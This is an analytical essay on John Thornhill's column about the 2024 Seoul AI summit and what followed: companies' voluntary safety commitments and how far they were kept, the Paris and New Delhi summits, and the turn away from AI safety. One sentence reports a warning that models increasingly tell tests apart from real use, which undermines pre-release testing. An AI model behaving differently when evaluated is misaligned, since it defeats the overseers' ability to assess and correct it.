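Thornhill welcomed one result of the Seoul summit and told governments to go much further. Searches found no column of his on the Paris or New Delhi summits, so his opinion of them is unknown.

### The Seoul column

Thornhill (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson is right*, used an actor's complaint to discuss the Seoul summit. The FT published the column in the week of the summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024, and The Irish Times reprinted it on 30 May. Johansson had refused OpenAI's requests to use her voice, then found that its new GPT-4o chatbot had a voice "eerily similar" to hers. She asked for more transparency and for laws to protect individual rights. OpenAI paused the voice and later said it belonged to another actor.

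Thornhill wrote that officials in Seoul might have thought this a celebrity tantrum, but he linked it to three wider worries about generative AI: stolen identities, weakened intellectual property and lost trust. He spent most of the column on trust. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, had just resigned, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had left too. The previous November, he had been among the board members who tried to remove Altman as chief executive, and Thornhill thought his departure removed another counterweight to Altman. Google had also stumbled when its Gemini chatbot produced images of Black and Asian Nazi stormtroopers.

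Thornhill's remedy was disclosure. He cited Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten developers on 100 indicators, including access to data and the effects of their models on society. The large companies had improved over six months, but some models remained "extremely opaque". Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre behind the index, told Thornhill he worried most about a few organisations controlling what future AI systems say and do. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned him that big companies could use regulation to entrench their power, and said policymakers should pay more attention to start-ups. Casado's firm invests in start-ups, and Thornhill had taught his readers in March 2023 to discount such self-interested advice.

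At the Seoul summit, ten nations and the EU agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes. Thornhill called this "welcome", but wanted the institutes to "dig much deeper into the powerful corporate structures" that deploy AI models.

Thornhill distrusted the companies as much as he had in 2023. In the earlier columns he wanted outsiders to inspect algorithms, and now he also wanted them to look at who runs the companies and who can overrule them. That was an understandable addition after OpenAI's staff and investors had defeated its board. He did not repeat his demand for a power to restrict how companies use AI, but one short column is weak evidence that he had given it up. Disclosure would not replace such a power, because a company can be open about a product's dangers and still sell it.

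Thornhill also passed over the summit's best-known result, the safety promises that 16 companies made on its first day.

### What the companies promised

South Korea and the UK co-hosted what CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls a "mini summit", held partly online. Transformer reported that week that the companies signing the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Zhipu's signature was notable because China had not joined the testing agreement at Bletchley.

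Each company undertook to:

- assess the severe risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release
- set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable unless it reduced them
- explain how it would keep its models below the thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

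The promise to stop was stronger than anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley, and closer to the restrictions Thornhill had wanted. But each company would set its own thresholds, test its own models and decide whether they had crossed those thresholds. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to this arrangement.

The commitments were voluntary, with no inspections or penalties. Binding commitments would have needed a treaty or matching national laws, because the signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and no regulator had authority over them all. Officials had also settled most of the agreements before the delegates arrived, which left little room to bargain for more. On the day the companies signed, EU ministers approved the AI Act, which carries fines. Capelouto (2024), in *The AI safety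 movement is waning*, mentioned both events and collected opinions that the push for AI safety was already weakening.

### How far they kept their word

The promise to publish a framework by a deadline is the easiest to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had not signed at Seoul, so ten of the 16 original signatories were on the list, including xAI, which had published only a draft. Mistral, the French company whose success its government celebrated in Paris, was not on it.

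It is much harder to tell whether the companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025 TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

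The Paris summit was the one occasion governments had arranged for checking on the companies' frameworks. Its organisers left out any follow-up with the companies, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. A company that had missed the deadline therefore faced no diplomatic consequences.

The promise to stop looked weaker after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023 the company's own policy had committed it to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe later cited the decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

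A month before the change, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had both said at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace. Miailhe reports in *Korea’s role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI* that Amodei said this wasn't happening because a deal for rivals to all slow down together would be very hard to enforce. Hogarth had described the same problem in 2023.

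The Seoul promise had no exemption for a company whose rivals kept going, so Anthropic's decision is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise, if not its wording. Two months later, the company withheld Claude Mythos from public release. It can evidently still hold a model back, but it has kept more freedom to decide when.

### From safety to action

The organisers called the first meeting an AI Safety Summit and the third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, an AI Action Summit. The French had wanted a different subject well before Donald Trump returned to office. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment noted that a French government commission on AI had called existential risks hypothetical. Carnegie advised France to persuade other countries that its concerns were genuine and went beyond protecting French AI companies.

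Bouverot (2025), President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, wrote that countries had to reconcile innovation with sovereignty and social and environmental responsibility. She listed loss of control among the public's concerns, but the hosts gave it much less attention.

Money featured heavily at the Paris summit. France announced more than €109bn of investment in AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The summit also launched Current AI, a non-profit fund for AI in the public interest. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) put the initial pledges at €400mn, towards a five-year goal of €2.5bn. Current AI is the closest any summit has come to the publicly minded alternative to a private race that Hogarth wanted and Thornhill admired, but it funds useful projects and was never meant to take over the building of frontier models.

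On the second day, JD Vance, the US vice-president, said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Fifteen months earlier, his predecessor, Harris, had gone to London to argue for a broader idea of safety. Adamson and Madhani (2025), of the Associated Press, described Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry as a rebuke to Europe, and saw a widening three-way rift over the technology.

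### The statement and the refusals

The final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Counts of its signatories range from 57 to 61, partly because some include regional and international bodies. China signed, but the United States and the UK refused.

The signatories wanted AI to be accessible, ethical and trustworthy, to improve working life and to use resources sustainably. They favoured open models and a larger role for the United Nations. They also wanted to avoid concentration in the AI market but did not say how. Liang had raised a similar worry with Thornhill the year before.

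They wrote very little about safety. They only "noted" the voluntary commitments from the earlier meetings, according to eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university lecture slides, that they did not mention the International AI Safety Report, the review that governments had commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley. Bengio's team had published the first full edition less than two weeks earlier.

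Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. The British government told the FT that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. The Americans, to judge by Vance's speech, disliked international rules of this kind altogether. The British complaint about vagueness was fair, but the Bletchley Declaration, which British officials had worked hard to get others to sign, was hardly more practical. By the end of the Paris summit week, the British government had taken the word "safety" out of the name of its AI institute.

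### The argument over Paris

Many people who worry about advanced AI thought the summit had wasted two years of work. Bengio said world leaders had missed an opportunity to take major risks more seriously, in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accused the summit of promoting AI instead of confronting AGI. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* contrasted the proceedings with the forecasts of people building the technology. Hassabis thought AGI might arrive within five years, and Amodei expected human-level AI by 2027 and was almost certain it would arrive by 2030. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, thought the 799-word statement did almost nothing to make AI safer.

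Others welcomed the change of subject. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) thought the summit's lasting result was a chance to push existential risk to the margins of debate permanently. Acemoglu (2025), an economist who attended, found it "a breath of fresh air" to discuss what people want from AI while Silicon Valley and the White House were calling for acceleration. Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. They wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that AI's own sustainability had entered international politics and would stay there.

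In 2023, Thornhill had borrowed Tasioulas's distinction between the safety and ethics camps. Tasioulas himself took a position between them. In *The Paris AI Summit*, he, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats but called the meeting a missed opportunity for global governance.

That is the most persuasive of these judgements. Workers and people wrongly refused a loan deserve governments' attention as much as anyone who fears AGI, and only one of the four round tables at Bletchley had dealt with their concerns. Yet the signatories in Paris accepted no duties towards them either. The summit would be much easier to defend if it had replaced vague promises about catastrophe with firm ones about employment. It mainly benefited investors and the French technology industry.

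Amodei and Hassabis have a commercial interest in their forecasts, but events have since supported the narrower case for keeping safety on the agenda. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking abilities, which are alarming even to someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction. Governments had named cybersecurity as a particular worry at Bletchley, and they could have continued working on it in Paris alongside the new subjects.

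### After Paris

The retreat from safety extended beyond the summits. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) found that the word "safety" did not appear in the AI statement that the G7 group of rich democracies issued that summer.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the global South. The hosts chose the themes of People, Planet and Progress, and the Carnegie Endowment described the meeting as centred on the practical effects of AI. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, called it the "logical conclusion" of the turn from safety and regulation towards innovation that had begun in Paris.

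Bengio's team released an interim report in time for Seoul and the first full edition in January 2025. It added two shorter updates that autumn because the field was changing too fast for a yearly review. The second full edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. In it, the team warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. This is a problem for any plan that depends on outside auditors, including Thornhill's.

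In November 2026 Macron returned to AI safety, which his own summit had played down, but this time he was supported by about a tenth as many governments. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

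Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Thornhill had wanted independent oversight in 2023, but Guterres has no power to impose it.

### What the summits changed

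Bengio's report is the clearest result of the summits. Governments commissioned it at one summit, and its editors timed each main edition for another. Scientists would have reviewed the evidence anyway, but probably without a panel nominated by some 30 governments.

The effect on company frameworks is smaller and easier to overstate. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul meeting. Those three would very likely have had frameworks without the commitments. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, within days of the deadline, so it very probably influenced them. In September 2025 California made publishing such a framework a legal duty for the largest developers. Its legislators had their own reasons, but the companies could hardly call the duty impractical when most of them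 were already publishing frameworks.

The summits had little influence on other events. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Bletchley. France had doubts about existential risk before Vance's speech, and the G7 said nothing about safety, which suggests that the mood changed in Paris for reasons beyond the host's choice of agenda. The revival of interest in late 2026 probably had more to do with models' new capabilities than with any earlier declaration.

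Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, suspects that the summits did harm. He argues that technology companies favour safety work on their models as an alternative to legislation, and cites Bletchley and the institute it produced as a prime example. Britain fits the pattern, since it has an admired institute and still no AI law. But Sunak was already reluctant to regulate, so the summit may only have given him a more respectable reason not to, and the EU passed its AI law despite taking part in the same meetings.
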